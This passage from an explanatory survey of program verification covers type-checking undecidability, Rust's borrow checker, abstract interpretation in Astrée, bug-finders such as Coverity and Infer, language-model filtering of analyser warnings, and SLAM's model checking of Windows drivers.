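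Wells concluded that no functional language would combine all of System F with fully automatic inference. If inference might never finish, a compiler would have to give up at some arbitrary point, and the next version might reject a program that this one accepted. Language designers can still use the richer types if programmers write some of them down. Inferring System F types is undecidable, as is finding loop invariants, but checking them is routine when the program states every type, including the type at which it uses each polymorphic function.

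Type checking in Java is undecidable, even though programmers must write most types themselves. A Java compiler must often decide whether one type is a subtype of another, meaning that values of the first can be used wherever values of the second can. Grigore (2016), in *Java Generics are Turing Complete*, showed how to convert any Turing machine and input into class declarations and two types, such that the first type is a subtype of the second if and only if the machine halts. Each type is a long series of nested class names, and together the two types represent the machine's tape. To test whether one is a subtype of the other, the checker replaces names at the front of one type according to the class declarations, then tests the resulting pair with the two sides swapped. Grigore chose the declarations so that these replacements carry out the machine's steps.

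A Java type checker can still be correct whenever it gives an answer, but it cannot terminate with an answer on every program. Grigore also cites a proof by Nada Amin and Ross Tate that Java's type system is unsound, which is a separate defect. Language designers can avoid Grigore's construction by restricting class declarations, which roughly amounts to limiting the length of the Turing machine's tape. C# and Scala adopted this restriction, though Scala's type checking remains undecidable for other reasons. *Python Type Hints are Turing Complete* (2022) applied Grigore's method to Python.

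Ordinary programmers are unlikely to notice this. Grigore generated Java code that made the checker recognise one simple pattern of letters, but the code exceeded a gigabyte and was too large for the compiler to process in reasonable time. He considered the result mainly theoretical, except where an attacker might choose the types.

### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Rust, which began at Mozilla, uses types to exclude a more dangerous class of errors. In C and C++, a program can keep a pointer to memory it has released. If another part of the program reuses that memory, using the old pointer can read or overwrite that part's data, and attackers can exploit this. Many languages avoid the problem with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Rust instead avoids it by having the compiler check the program's text.

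Each value in Rust has one owner. When a program passes a list to another function or thread, ownership normally moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use by the previous owner. When an owner goes out of scope, the compiler inserts the code that frees the memory. A program can also lend a value through a reference. The compiler's borrow checker ensures that, at any time, a value has either one reference that can change it or any number of references that can only read it. It also ensures that no reference outlives the value. These rules prevent the use of freed memory and data races, in which one thread changes data while another accesses it without coordination.

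Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, explain the rules with an example much like this one:

```
let mut v = vec![1, 2];
let head = &mut v[0];
v.push(3);
*head = 23;
```

The second line creates a reference to the first element of the list. The third line adds an element, which may require moving the whole list to a larger piece of memory. The last line would then write to the old location. Rust rejects the program because `push` would change the list while `head` is still in use.

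The same rule rejects programs that are perfectly safe:

```
let mut v = vec![1, 2];
let a = &mut v[0];
let b = &mut v[1];
*a = 10;
*b = 20;
```

The two references point to different elements, so they cannot interfere. But the type of the indexing operation records only that the result borrows from v, not which element it refers to, so the compiler treats each reference as a loan of the whole list. A more precise checker could handle the constants 0 and 1, but with v[i] and v[j], whether i and j differ may depend on an arbitrary computation.

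### Unsafe code and the RustBelt proof

Some data structures cannot be written efficiently under these rules. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", inside which they can use raw pointers that the borrow checker does not track. Library developers are supposed to wrap such code in an interface that no caller can misuse. For example, Rust's standard library uses unsafe code inside a function that splits a list into two parts that do not overlap, so that a program can change both at once.

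Another example is `Cell`, a container whose contents a program can change through any number of shared references. This is safe, even though it seems to break the language's central rule, because a program can only copy the contents out, never obtain a shared reference into them, and because the type system prevents two threads from sharing a `Cell`.

Progress and preservation cannot justify such libraries. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* that the method applies only to programs that are entirely well typed, whereas many real programs rely on unsafe code somewhere. In practice, users had found several soundness errors in Rust, including one in 2015 that arose from the interaction of libraries that each seemed safe on their own.

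Jung and colleagues returned to Milner's older idea and defined each type by how its values behave, whether or not the checker would accept the code that implements them. They proved that each typing rule is correct under this definition, and that a program that meets it never performs an illegal memory access or a data race. For each library with unsafe code, they derived a condition from its interface that the implementation must satisfy. They proved these conditions for versions of `Cell`, the lock `Mutex` and several other standard libraries, and a proof checker confirmed the whole proof. Anyone who writes a new unsafe library can add a proof for it without redoing the rest.

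The result covers a model language, not the Rust compiler. The model leaves out some features, including traits, which describe what operations a type supports. It also assumes stronger guarantees about the order of memory operations than real processors provide. Work on the model still exposed a previously unknown soundness error in Rust. Most unsafe code in use has no such proof, so its safety depends on programmers' care.

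### Memory-safety bugs in Android

According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, as Google wrote more of its new code in Rust. Google engineer Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 memory-safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, counting both Google's own and outside code in five languages. Google also used other defences, so these trends alone don't show how much Rust contributed.

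Vander Stoep compares the languages more directly. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 per million. The Rust bug was a write past the end of a buffer. Google fixed it before release, and Android's hardened memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway.

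A single bug is a small sample, but chance cannot explain the difference. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the Rust figure is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. Differences between the two bodies of code are a more serious concern. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its bugs, and Vander Stoep does not adjust for age or component type. These differences would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap. About 4% of the Rust code, some 200,000 lines, was in unsafe blocks. If those lines had been as faulty as the C and C++ code, they alone would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities.

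He also found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. He compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom used both languages, but nobody assigned tasks to languages at random. The figures also leave out the main drawback of a strict type checker, which is that programmers have to rewrite safe programs that the compiler rejects. They do this work before the change reaches review.

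## Static analysers: Astrée and Infer

A static analyser takes a program as written and calculates which errors could occur when it runs, whereas a type checker makes programmers rewrite safe programs that break its rules. The analyser must find loop invariants, which Turing, Floyd and Hoare expected a person to supply. No algorithm can find strong enough invariants for every program, so a sound analyser that always finishes must raise false alarms on some safe programs. Astrée's developers brought false alarms close to zero by designing the tool, which analyses aircraft software, for one narrow family of programs. The developers of Coverity and Infer, which check ordinary commercial code, accepted missing some errors because they wanted warnings that programmers would act on.

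### Abstract interpretation

Astrée applies abstract interpretation, a theory of approximation that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in Grenoble and presented in a 1977 paper. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot traces the theory to a 1973 summer school where Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants. Radhia Cousot, who attended, had the idea of calculating the invariants instead. She started with intervals to keep the calculation feasible.

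An analysis of this kind has five ingredients:

1. A concrete state gives the value of every variable. The strongest invariant at a point in the program is the set of all states in which some run reaches that point. No algorithm can compute this set for every program.
2. An abstract domain is a collection of simpler descriptions that a machine can store and compare. In the interval domain, a description gives each variable a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite.
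3. The abstraction map α takes a set of states to the smallest description that covers it. For a single variable, α({1, 2, 5}) = [1, 5].
4. The concretisation map γ takes a description back to the set of all states that fit it, so γ([1, 5]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Applying α and then γ may add states, here 3 and 4, but never loses one.
5. Each command has an abstract counterpart, which turns a description of the states before the command into a description of the states after it. For x := x + 1, the interval [a, b] becomes [a + 1, b + 1]. The test x < 100 cuts [0, 500] down to [0, 99]. Where two branches of the program meet, the analyser takes the join of their intervals, which is the smallest interval that contains both.

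Each abstract counterpart must cover every state that the real command can produce. If they all do, induction over the steps of a run shows that the descriptions cover all runs, so the analyser is sound. Its developers have to prove this condition only once for each kind of command.

### Widening and narrowing

Loops are the difficult case. Take a loop that counts to 100:

```
x := 0
while x < 100 do
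    x := x + 1
```

A run reaches the head of the loop either from the first line, with x = 0, or after a pass through the body. The interval X at the loop head should therefore satisfy this equation, where ⊔ stands for the join:

X = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ∩ [−∞, 99]) + 1)

A solution is a fixed point, like those Clarke used to characterise invariants. More generally, any interval that contains the result of applying the right-hand side to it is an invariant, since no pass of the loop can lead out of it. The obvious way to solve the equation is to start with the empty interval and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. This gives [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on up to [0, 100], which no longer changes. The process takes about a hundred rounds, and for a loop without an upper limit it would never end.

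Widening forces the calculation to end. The analyser compares two successive rounds, and if a bound has changed, moves it to infinity. Here [0, 1] follows [0, 0], so the upper bound has changed and the next candidate is [0, ∞]. The analyser checks this candidate by putting it into the right-hand side. The test cuts it to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and the join with [0, 0] gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞], so [0, ∞] is an invariant. The calculation must end because there are finitely many variables, each with two bounds, and a bound that has reached infinity cannot move again.

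The result is correct but weak. At the exit, where x < 100 is false, it implies only that x lies in [100, ∞]. Narrowing recovers some of the lost precision. Applying the right-hand side to an invariant gives another invariant that is at least as tight, in this case the interval [0, 100] already produced by the check above. Since x is also at least 100 at the exit, the analyser has proved that x = 100 there.

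Narrowing does not always help. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop repeats x := 0.5x + 1 forever. The values 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... approach 2, but widening gives [0, ∞], and narrowing cannot lower the upper bound because 0.5 × ∞ + 1 is still ∞. The analyser would then warn that x may overflow. Formulas of this shape are common in control software, so Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues gave Astrée a list of thresholds (*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, 2003). When a bound changes, widening moves it only to the next threshold. With the thresholds 1, 10, 100 and so on, the analyser tries [0, 1], which fails because 1 leads to 1.5, and then [0, 10], which succeeds because 10 leads to 6. Any threshold of 2 or more would work, so nobody has to know the exact limit.

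Further rounds would tighten [0, 10] to [0, 6], [0, 4], [0, 3] and so on, without ever reaching [0, 2]. A narrowing operator must therefore also end such a sequence after finitely many steps. Stopping at any point is safe because every interval in the sequence is an invariant.

Cousot points out that the resulting invariant is always sound but, by Rice's theorem, may be imprecise. Precision can depend on how a programmer writes the test. Replacing x < 100 with x ≠ 100 in the counting loop does not change the program's behaviour. But after widening to [0, ∞], the new test removes only 100 from the middle of the interval, which leaves the bounds unchanged. Narrowing then cannot tighten them, and the analyser warns of an overflow that cannot happen.

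### False alarms and finer domains

Joins also lose information. This program divides by a number that is either −1 or 1:

```
if c then x := -1 else x := 1
y := 1 / x
```

After the conditional, the analyser joins [−1, −1] and [1, 1] into [−1, 1]. This interval contains 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero, which is a false alarm.

A finer domain removes the false alarm. If the analyser also records whether a variable is even or odd, the description after the conditional is "x is odd and lies in [−1, 1]", which excludes 0. Astrée can also postpone the join, which Blanchet and colleagues call trace partitioning. The analyser then follows the code after the conditional once for each branch. The code divides by −1 in one case and 1 in the other, so the analyser finds no error. The number of cases doubles with each such conditional, reaching 1,024 after ten in a row, so Astrée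 partitions only inside selected functions and joins the cases when each function returns.

The lecture slides *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) give another example of a false alarm that tracking parity would remove. A program computes the absolute value of x, where x is known to be odd. The possible results are 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the best interval is [1, ∞]. But the smallest interval containing all odd numbers is [−∞, ∞], so the analyser computes [0, ∞] for the absolute value. If the program later divides by the result, the analyser raises an alarm because this interval includes zero, even though the interval domain can express [1, ∞], which would have avoided the alarm.

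Bruni and Gori call a domain complete for an operation if applying the operation to descriptions loses no information that the domain could have expressed. A domain that records only signs is complete for multiplication but not for addition, because the sign of a positive plus a negative number depends on their sizes. For the operations of ordinary programs, every domain has a least refinement that is complete. The interval domain is this refinement for signs and addition.

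Refining an analyser cannot remove every false alarm for all programs. Parity no longer helps when the program uses −2 and 2, since 0 is also even. The developer can add another domain for that case, but someone will write code that defeats it too. In *The Verification Grand Challenge and Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot explains why no domain can work for every program. Some finite domain is sufficient for any one program and specification, but finding it amounts to finding the proof. A domain with every invariant that any program might need would have to include all statements of arithmetic, and no algorithm can decide which of those imply which. This fits the extension of Rice's theorem to analysers, by which no sound analyser is the best for a non-trivial semantic domain. The practical alternative is to choose a family of programs whose proofs need only a few kinds of invariant.

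### How Astrée's developers reduced 1,200 false alarms to 11

An arithmetic overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. IEEE CSS (2019), the IEEE's control-engineering society, says the loss renewed interest in formal verification. Airbus then evaluated the existing tools. Mauborgne, one of Astrée's developers, lists the difficulties in the talk *ASTRÉE*. Airbus had no formal specifications, and could neither hire highly trained experts nor investigate many false alarms. Bug-finders were of little use because Airbus's strict production rules left few bugs to find. Patrick Cousot claimed that abstract interpretation made it possible to specialise an analyser for a class of programs, and the Astrée project began informally at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris in December 2001.

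Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work in a large program. Cousot calculates that one false alarm per 100 risky operations gives 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 such operations. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a person would need several years to rule out the errors by hand in a program of a few hundred thousand lines if the false alarm rate were 5%.

Astrée is designed to prove that a C program never causes a run-time error, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or access beyond the end of an array. The rules of C and of the target machine define these errors, so users do not have to write a specification. Proving that flight-control software has no such errors does not show that it flies the aircraft correctly.

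The programs in Astrée's family control machines such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers draw a block diagram, and another tool generates most of the C code from it. Each program has one main loop, which reads the sensors, computes new outputs, writes them and waits for the next tick of a clock. The code contains no recursion and no dynamic memory allocation, meaning that it never requests more memory while running. These restrictions remove two sources of approximation:

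- Without recursion, the analyser can treat every function call as if the function's body stood in its place, so it never has to merge the effects of different calls.
- Without dynamic allocation, the program has a fixed list of variables, so the analyser can track exactly where each pointer may lead.

The user also supplies ranges for the sensor inputs and a maximum running time. A maximum is realistic because every flight ends, and without one Astrée would correctly report that a counter incremented at every clock tick would eventually overflow.

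The developers began with an earlier analyser and a control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. The program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables, and the first analysis raised 1,200 alarms. For each sample alarm, they traced the calculation backwards to the point where the analyser lost precision. If the domain could express the missing invariant, they improved the widening or the way the analyser handled a command. Otherwise they added a new domain. One change often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because a loss of precision affects every later result that depends on the imprecise value.

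One simple change was to simplify expressions before evaluating them. If X lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates X − 0.2 × X as [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of X as independent. Astrée first simplifies the expression to 0.8 × X and obtains [0, 0.8]. It allows for rounding errors when it does this, because arithmetic on a processor does not follow the laws of algebra exactly.

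Eliminating other alarms required tracking relations between variables. The octagon domain records bounds on individual variables and on sums and differences of two variables, such as x − y ≤ 3. Applying it to all variables at once would have been far too slow, so Astrée groups variables that the program uses together into small, overlapping packs. A typical run used 2,600 packs of about four variables each, but only 400 of the packs improved the result. Another domain links Boolean variables to numbers. Its packs sometimes contained up to 36 Boolean variables, which made the analysis very slow, but the developers found that the analysis was still precise enough with a limit of three.

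After this work, 11 alarms remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes if it reused the list of helpful packs from an earlier run.

### Use at Airbus

By November 2003, the remaining alarms were gone. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project's web page, reports that Astrée proved fully automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, has no run-time errors. The proof took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory. In a talk, Cousot (2007) put a second version of the A340 software at 250,000 lines and the A380 program at a million. Astrée analysed the A380's control code in 14 hours without a false alarm, according to IEEE CSS.

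A report by two Airbus engineers shows how much work lies behind a count of zero. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines, and each run took about six hours. They reduced the number of alarms in three stages:

1. The first run raised 467 alarms. Many came from one small routine, which the program used repeatedly. Each use made the calculated range of a variable at least 200 times wider, until it covered every number the machine could represent. Airbus could not fix this itself. The developers found that Astrée was widening too often and added an option to do it half as often, which left 327 alarms.
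2. Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between neighbouring entries, which was never 0. Astrée did not keep track of the fact that the two positions were always next to each other, so it considered pairs that included the same entry twice. The engineers inserted a directive that made Astrée analyse each position separately, and 11 alarms remained.
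3. The engineers then dealt with these one by one and reached zero.

At least one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. The program checks that two hardware registers each contain at least 25, then divides by their sum. But it reads the registers again for the division, and the hardware may have changed them since the check. A sound analyser has to keep reporting an error that can occur, so the only way to remove this alarm was to change the program or the assumptions about the registers.

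The engineers also tried Astrée on a program that converts data between formats, which is at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. One alarm concerned a table of 8,192 entries, of which the program had filled only the first 1,119 or so. The program reads a group of up to 342 entries that begins at position 1,117 at the latest. Using intervals alone, Astrée could not rule out a read as far as position 1,458. Groups that start late in the table are short, so a bound on the sum of start and length excludes such a read. The octagon domain can express that bound, and Astrée found it once the engineers added a directive. The alarm remained until the developers improved how the interval and octagon domains share information. Delmas and Souyris concluded that any change to a program might make the analysis too imprecise again, and that the supplier must be ready to adapt the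 analyser when this happens.

One unexamined alarm can hide other errors, so Astrée's result is a proof only if no alarms remain or a person has ruled out each one. After reporting a possible error, Astrée assumes that the run stops there if the error occurs, because C does not define what happens next. Suppose i lies between 0 and 10, and the program writes to position i of an array with four elements. Astrée reports this and then continues as if i were at most 3. On a real machine, a write to position 5 might set another variable to 0 and cause a division by zero later, but Astrée gives no separate warning about that division.

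These figures come from Astrée's developers and from a customer that worked closely with them, and outsiders cannot repeat the analyses because the flight software is not public. The proofs also depend on Astrée being correct. Cousot argues that a proof of its correctness would only have to cover the part that checks the invariants, not the search for them, which is the most complicated part.

Users wanted equally good results for any C program. Cousot calls this impossible, since Astrée's domains will miss invariants needed to verify other programs. The developers nevertheless widened its range, later dropping the ban on dynamic memory allocation. A follow-up project, AstréeA, dealt with aircraft software in which several tasks run at once under an operating system. ANR's *INS*, a project summary from the French research agency, describes analysing such software as a much harder problem.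 The developers again targeted a specific class of errors and programs.

### Coverity: unsound by design

Most companies cannot adapt an analyser to each program, and their code does not follow the rules of aircraft software. Coverity, which grew out of research by Dawson Engler's group at Stanford University, became one of the best-known commercial analysers for such code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes what Coverity's developers learned from selling it. They tried to find as many errors as possible, not to prove that there were none. When a construct caused too many false alarms or was too complicated to analyse, the tool could ignore it, and in extreme cases it skipped whole functions or files.

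A bug-finder can use evidence that is too weak for a proof. For example, if a function uses a pointer and only afterwards tests whether it is null, the programmer has probably made a mistake, because either the test is unnecessary or the earlier use can crash. Engler's group showed that a tool can report such contradictions without knowing what values the pointer can have.

Coverity's developers found that users began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. They aimed for less than 20%, and when they had to choose, they usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. These figures are percentages of all reports, whereas Cousot's 1% is a percentage of risky operations. Suppose a sound analyser checks a program with 100,000 risky operations, finds all 5 real errors and raises 1,000 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is 1% by Cousot's measure,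 but more than 99% of its reports are false.

The developers also avoided some analyses that worked well but were hard to explain. Users who could not follow the reasoning behind a warning tended to label it a false alarm, even when the bug was real. They then trusted the tool less and dismissed the next complicated warning more quickly. A new version that found more bugs could also cause trouble, because it made the customer's code seem to have become worse.

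### Infer and the timing of warnings

Facebook acquired Infer in 2013 when it bought Monoidics, a London start-up. Infer uses separation logic, an extension of Floyd–Hoare logic to programs that change memory through pointers. It analyses each procedure separately and summarises what the procedure requires of the memory it uses and how it affects that memory. When a programmer changes a few procedures, Infer only has to reanalyse those and the ones that depend on them, so it can report on a change to a very large program within minutes.

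Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, report that this speed mattered more than they had expected. At first, they ran Infer overnight on the whole program and assigned the bugs it reported to developers. They believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the bugs. They then had Infer post its warnings as comments on new code changes during code review. Developers fixed more than 70% of the issues reported this way, although the analysis was the same.

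They give two explanations. A developer who receives a bug report about old code must stop other work and remember how it works, whereas the author of a change under review is already thinking about it. It is also hard to determine who should fix an old bug, but a new change has an obvious author. I would add that the two groups of bugs differ, because code that has been running for months has probably already had its most harmful bugs fixed. Developers may therefore have been right to give the rest low priority. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but a rise from almost zero to 70% is too large to attribute to this difference alone.

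A fix rate also does not measure accuracy, because developers sometimes change harmless code just to remove a warning and sometimes ignore real bugs. It does not account for the errors that Infer missed, either.

In 2020, Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, introduced incorrectness logic, a logic for finding bugs. In Hoare logic, the postcondition must include every state in which a run can end, and may also include states that no run can reach. In incorrectness logic, every state that satisfies the postcondition must be reachable by some run. An analysis that follows these rules may skip any number of runs, but every error it proves is real. Bruni and Gori's slides contrast the two approaches as over-approximation and under-approximation.

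### The case for and against unsound analysis

Two common features of programming languages show why even researchers who value soundness often give it up. A JavaScript program can build text while running and execute it as code. A Java program can use a feature called reflection to call a method whose name it reads from a file. If the analyser cannot determine the text or the name, a sound analysis must allow for almost any behaviour from that point on, so it would raise alarms about most of the remaining program.

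*In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), the manifesto by ten researchers that Kalhauge quotes, defends "soundy" analyses, which treat most of a language soundly but deliberately ignore a few such features. It argues that researchers tend to mention the omissions only in passing, so readers mistake a soundy analysis for a sound one. It asks researchers to list the features they leave out and investigate how much the omissions affect the results.

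Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz studied Clousot, Microsoft's analyser for .NET programs, in 2015. They added checks to six open-source projects to record whether Clousot's unsound assumptions held while the programs ran. Clousot had analysed a third of the methods soundly. Of the remaining methods, between 2% and 26%, depending on the project, violated an assumption at run time. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a violated assumption. This is encouraging, but six projects are a small sample, and the checks could only detect violations that occurred during the runs.

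Coverity, which is unsound, missed the Heartbleed bug of 2014. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used a length sent by the other computer without checking it, so an attacker could read secret data from a server's memory. Coverity's developers then added a rule of thumb that treats a number as untrusted if the program reverses the order of its bytes, since programs often do this with data from a network. With this rule, Coverity reported Heartbleed. A sound analyser that could handle the code would have reported the bug from the start, but probably among so many false alarms that nobody would have noticed it.

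Cousot argues in *Verification by Abstract Interpretation, Soundness and Abstract Induction* that unsound analysers are far easier to develop than sound ones. He attributes their commercial success to the way they organise the reported errors, and argues that this success does not extend to subtle errors or to software of aerospace quality. I think he is right about aircraft, where the last remaining error matters and a company can fund years of specialisation. For a social network's mobile app, an unsound tool whose warnings developers act on prevents more crashes than a sound one whose warnings nobody reads. Security software is harder to place because it is often as large and irregular as other commercial code, but attackers search for the errors that tools miss.

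### Language models as filters and assistants

Researchers have recently combined static analysers with large language models, which can use clues that analysers ignore, such as names and comments. One use is to separate true alarms from false ones. In a 2025 study of the Linux kernel, Haonan Li and colleagues built BugLens, which has a language model judge each warning from existing analysers in steps. The model assesses whether the suspicious value could do harm and whether checks elsewhere in the code prevent it. BugLens raised the share of warnings that were real bugs from 10% to 72%, and the warnings it kept included four previously unreported vulnerabilities.

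Another system, IRIS, uses a language model both before and after the analysis. Li, Dutta and Naik presented it in 2025 as an addition to CodeQL, an analyser that follows untrusted data through a program. CodeQL needs lists of the library functions that supply such data and the ones that are dangerous to pass it to. The lists people normally write are incomplete, so IRIS has the model extend them for each project, runs CodeQL, and then has the model filter the results. Of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55, though most of IRIS's warnings were still false.

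KNighter, which Chenyuan Yang and colleagues also presented in 2025, has the model write new analysers. The model reads a past fix to the Linux kernel and writes a small checker for the same kind of bug. KNighter keeps a checker only if it reports the bug in the code before the fix and not in the code after it. The checkers can then search the whole kernel, which would take a lot of computation with the model itself. They found 92 previously unknown bugs that had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average, and kernel developers confirmed 77 of them.

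All three studies used language models that companies have since replaced, so newer models may well do better. Even with a better model, though, dismissing Astrée's alarms would mean the result is no longer a proof, because one wrong dismissal may hide a real error. A model could instead propose where Astrée should partition its analysis, as the Airbus engineers did by hand. A poor proposal can waste time or leave an alarm in place, but it cannot make Astrée accept an unsafe program.

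## Model checking and termination proofs: SLAM and Terminator

Astrée's developers removed false alarms by hand, adding domains for facts that the analyser had lost. SLAM, a Microsoft tool for checking Windows device drivers, adds such facts automatically for each program. It relies on model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a finite system. Terminator, a later Microsoft tool, uses the same techniques to prove that drivers never get stuck in a loop. Deciding whether a program terminates is the halting problem, so Terminator cannot work on every program, but it works on many real ones.

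### Model checking

Clarke and Emerson proposed model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France. The system being checked must have finitely many states, so it can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each state to each possible next state. The specification is a formula of temporal logic, which can express statements about whole runs, such as "two processes never use the printer at once" or "every request eventually gets an answer".

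Whether the graph satisfies the formula is decidable. Suppose we want to know whether every run eventually reaches a state where p holds. (A halted program counts as staying in its last state for ever, so every state has a successor.)

1. Mark every state where p holds.
2. Mark every state whose successors all have a mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

Every round but the last marks at least one new state, so the procedure ends. The property holds if the start state is marked. If the start state is unmarked, at least one of its successors is also unmarked, and the same is true of that successor. A run can therefore stay in unmarked states forever, and since there are finitely many states, it can do so by repeating a cycle. The model checker outputs this run as a counterexample. If p is "the program has halted", the procedure decides whether a finite-state program always halts.

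According to Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis in *Turing Lecture*, model checking's running time for one widely used temporal logic grows only in proportion to the size of the graph times the length of the formula. But the graph can be very large. If each process can be idle, waiting or printing, ten processes have up to 3^10 = 59,049 joint states, and forty have up to about 12 billion billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method can avoid it on all systems.

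Many practical systems are regular enough to avoid the worst case. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student, realised that a model checker could store sets of states as compact Boolean formulas instead of listing them. The formula "the first bit is 0" describes half of all states, however many there are. Listing states works up to about a million. The new representation handled some systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised this to 10^120. The method fails on some circuits, including multipliers, because their formulas grow exponentially in this representation.

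Bounded model checking avoids that representation by converting the question of whether some run of k steps can violate the specification into one large Boolean formula, which it gives to a general-purpose solver. Emerson and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in which a solver found a bug 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. If the solver finds no violation, a longer run may still contain one.

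### How SLAM checks a driver

Programs that work with unbounded numbers and data structures have no finite graph to search. Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research, who began publishing on SLAM in 2000, therefore designed the tool to construct a simpler program and check that instead. They applied SLAM to device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. Many companies write drivers, and every driver must follow the same rules when it calls Windows functions. One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation.

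The retrospective *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains the method with an example much like this fragment:

```
if x > 0 then acquire()
count := count + 1
if x > 0 then release()
```

SLAM would proceed as follows:

1. Add a variable "locked", initially false, and code that enters an error state if the driver acquires a lock it already holds or releases one it does not hold. The driver obeys the rule if and only if no run reaches the error state.
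2. Replace the result with a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and calls but only true-or-false variables. Each variable stands for a predicate, which is a statement about the original program's state. At first the only predicate is "locked". The Boolean program contains no information about x, so both tests become free choices, and the second line becomes an instruction with no effect.
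3. Model-check the Boolean program. It has a run that skips `acquire()` but executes `release()`, which leads to the error state.
4. Test whether the original program can follow the same path. This would require x ≤ 0 at the first test and x > 0 at the second, although x does not change in between. A theorem prover shows that this is impossible, so the error is not real.
5. Take the predicate "x > 0" from this proof, add it as a second Boolean variable, and return to step 2.

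In the new Boolean program, both tests read the same variable, so each run executes either both calls or neither, and no run reaches the error state. Since the Boolean program over-approximates the driver, the driver obeys the rule too. If step 4 had found a suitable value of x, SLAM would have reported an error and the path to it.

Clarke and colleagues automated the same loop for hardware at about the same time and named it counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In software, even a Boolean program can have infinitely many states if its procedures are recursive and the stack of unfinished calls grows without limit. Step 3 is still decidable because a single stack is not enough to simulate a Turing machine. Clarke's incompleteness proof needed two stacks, which two recursive threads would provide, but SLAM handles only sequential programs.

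### Why the refinement may never end

Each refinement excludes the false error that prompted it, but infinitely many others may remain. Take this program, in which each assignment changes both variables at once:

```
x, y := 0, 0
while input() = 1 do
    x, y := x + 1, y + 1
while x ≠ 0 do
    x, y := x − 1, y − 1
if y ≠ 0 then error
```

The error is unreachable because x and y are always equal. Suppose the first false error path skips both loops, and the tool responds by adding the predicates x = 0 and y = 0. The next path goes through each loop once, so the tool adds x = 1 and y = 1. It can keep excluding longer and longer paths this way without ever finishing. The single predicate x = y would complete the proof, but a tool is not guaranteed to pick it.

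A better rule for choosing predicates could handle this program, but no rule can handle every program. If the loop always ended with the right answer, it would decide for every program whether it can reach an error, which Rice's theorem rules out. Microsoft stopped each check after a time limit. A timeout is similar to a false alarm from an analyser that always finishes, since in both cases the program may be safe but the user has no proof.

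### Results on Windows drivers

Microsoft packaged SLAM as the Static Driver Verifier (SDV) and distributed it to driver developers. The first version, which stayed inside the company, found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft had already tested well. These bugs mattered because other companies often copied code from the samples.

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives figures for SDV 2.0, released with Windows 7 in 2009. Microsoft ran it after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. The results depended on which of two Windows interfaces a driver used:

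| | Older interface (WDM) | Newer interface (WDF) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported defects that were real | 90% | 98% |
| Share of checks that ended without a result | 3.5% | 0.04% |

The newer interface is simpler, and its designers worked alongside the people who wrote the rules for SDV. If they could not express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface. The low failure rates therefore come partly from restricting the programs, as they did for Astrée.

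In a separate run, SDV checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The drivers had 450,000 lines in total, and the largest had about 30,000. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with a limit of 20 minutes each, and more than 97% ended in a proof or a reported bug. SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines or properties that depend on the shape of linked data structures.

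A proof by SDV also depends on handwritten rules and simplified versions of Windows functions. SDV's developers supplied these functions because a driver is not a complete program and calls Windows functions. If a simplified version omits something the real function can do, SDV may miss an error. Software engineers and interns with no background in verification wrote or revised 150 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0, although a senior manager had earlier remarked that writing rules took a PhD.

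### Terminator and the restated halting problem

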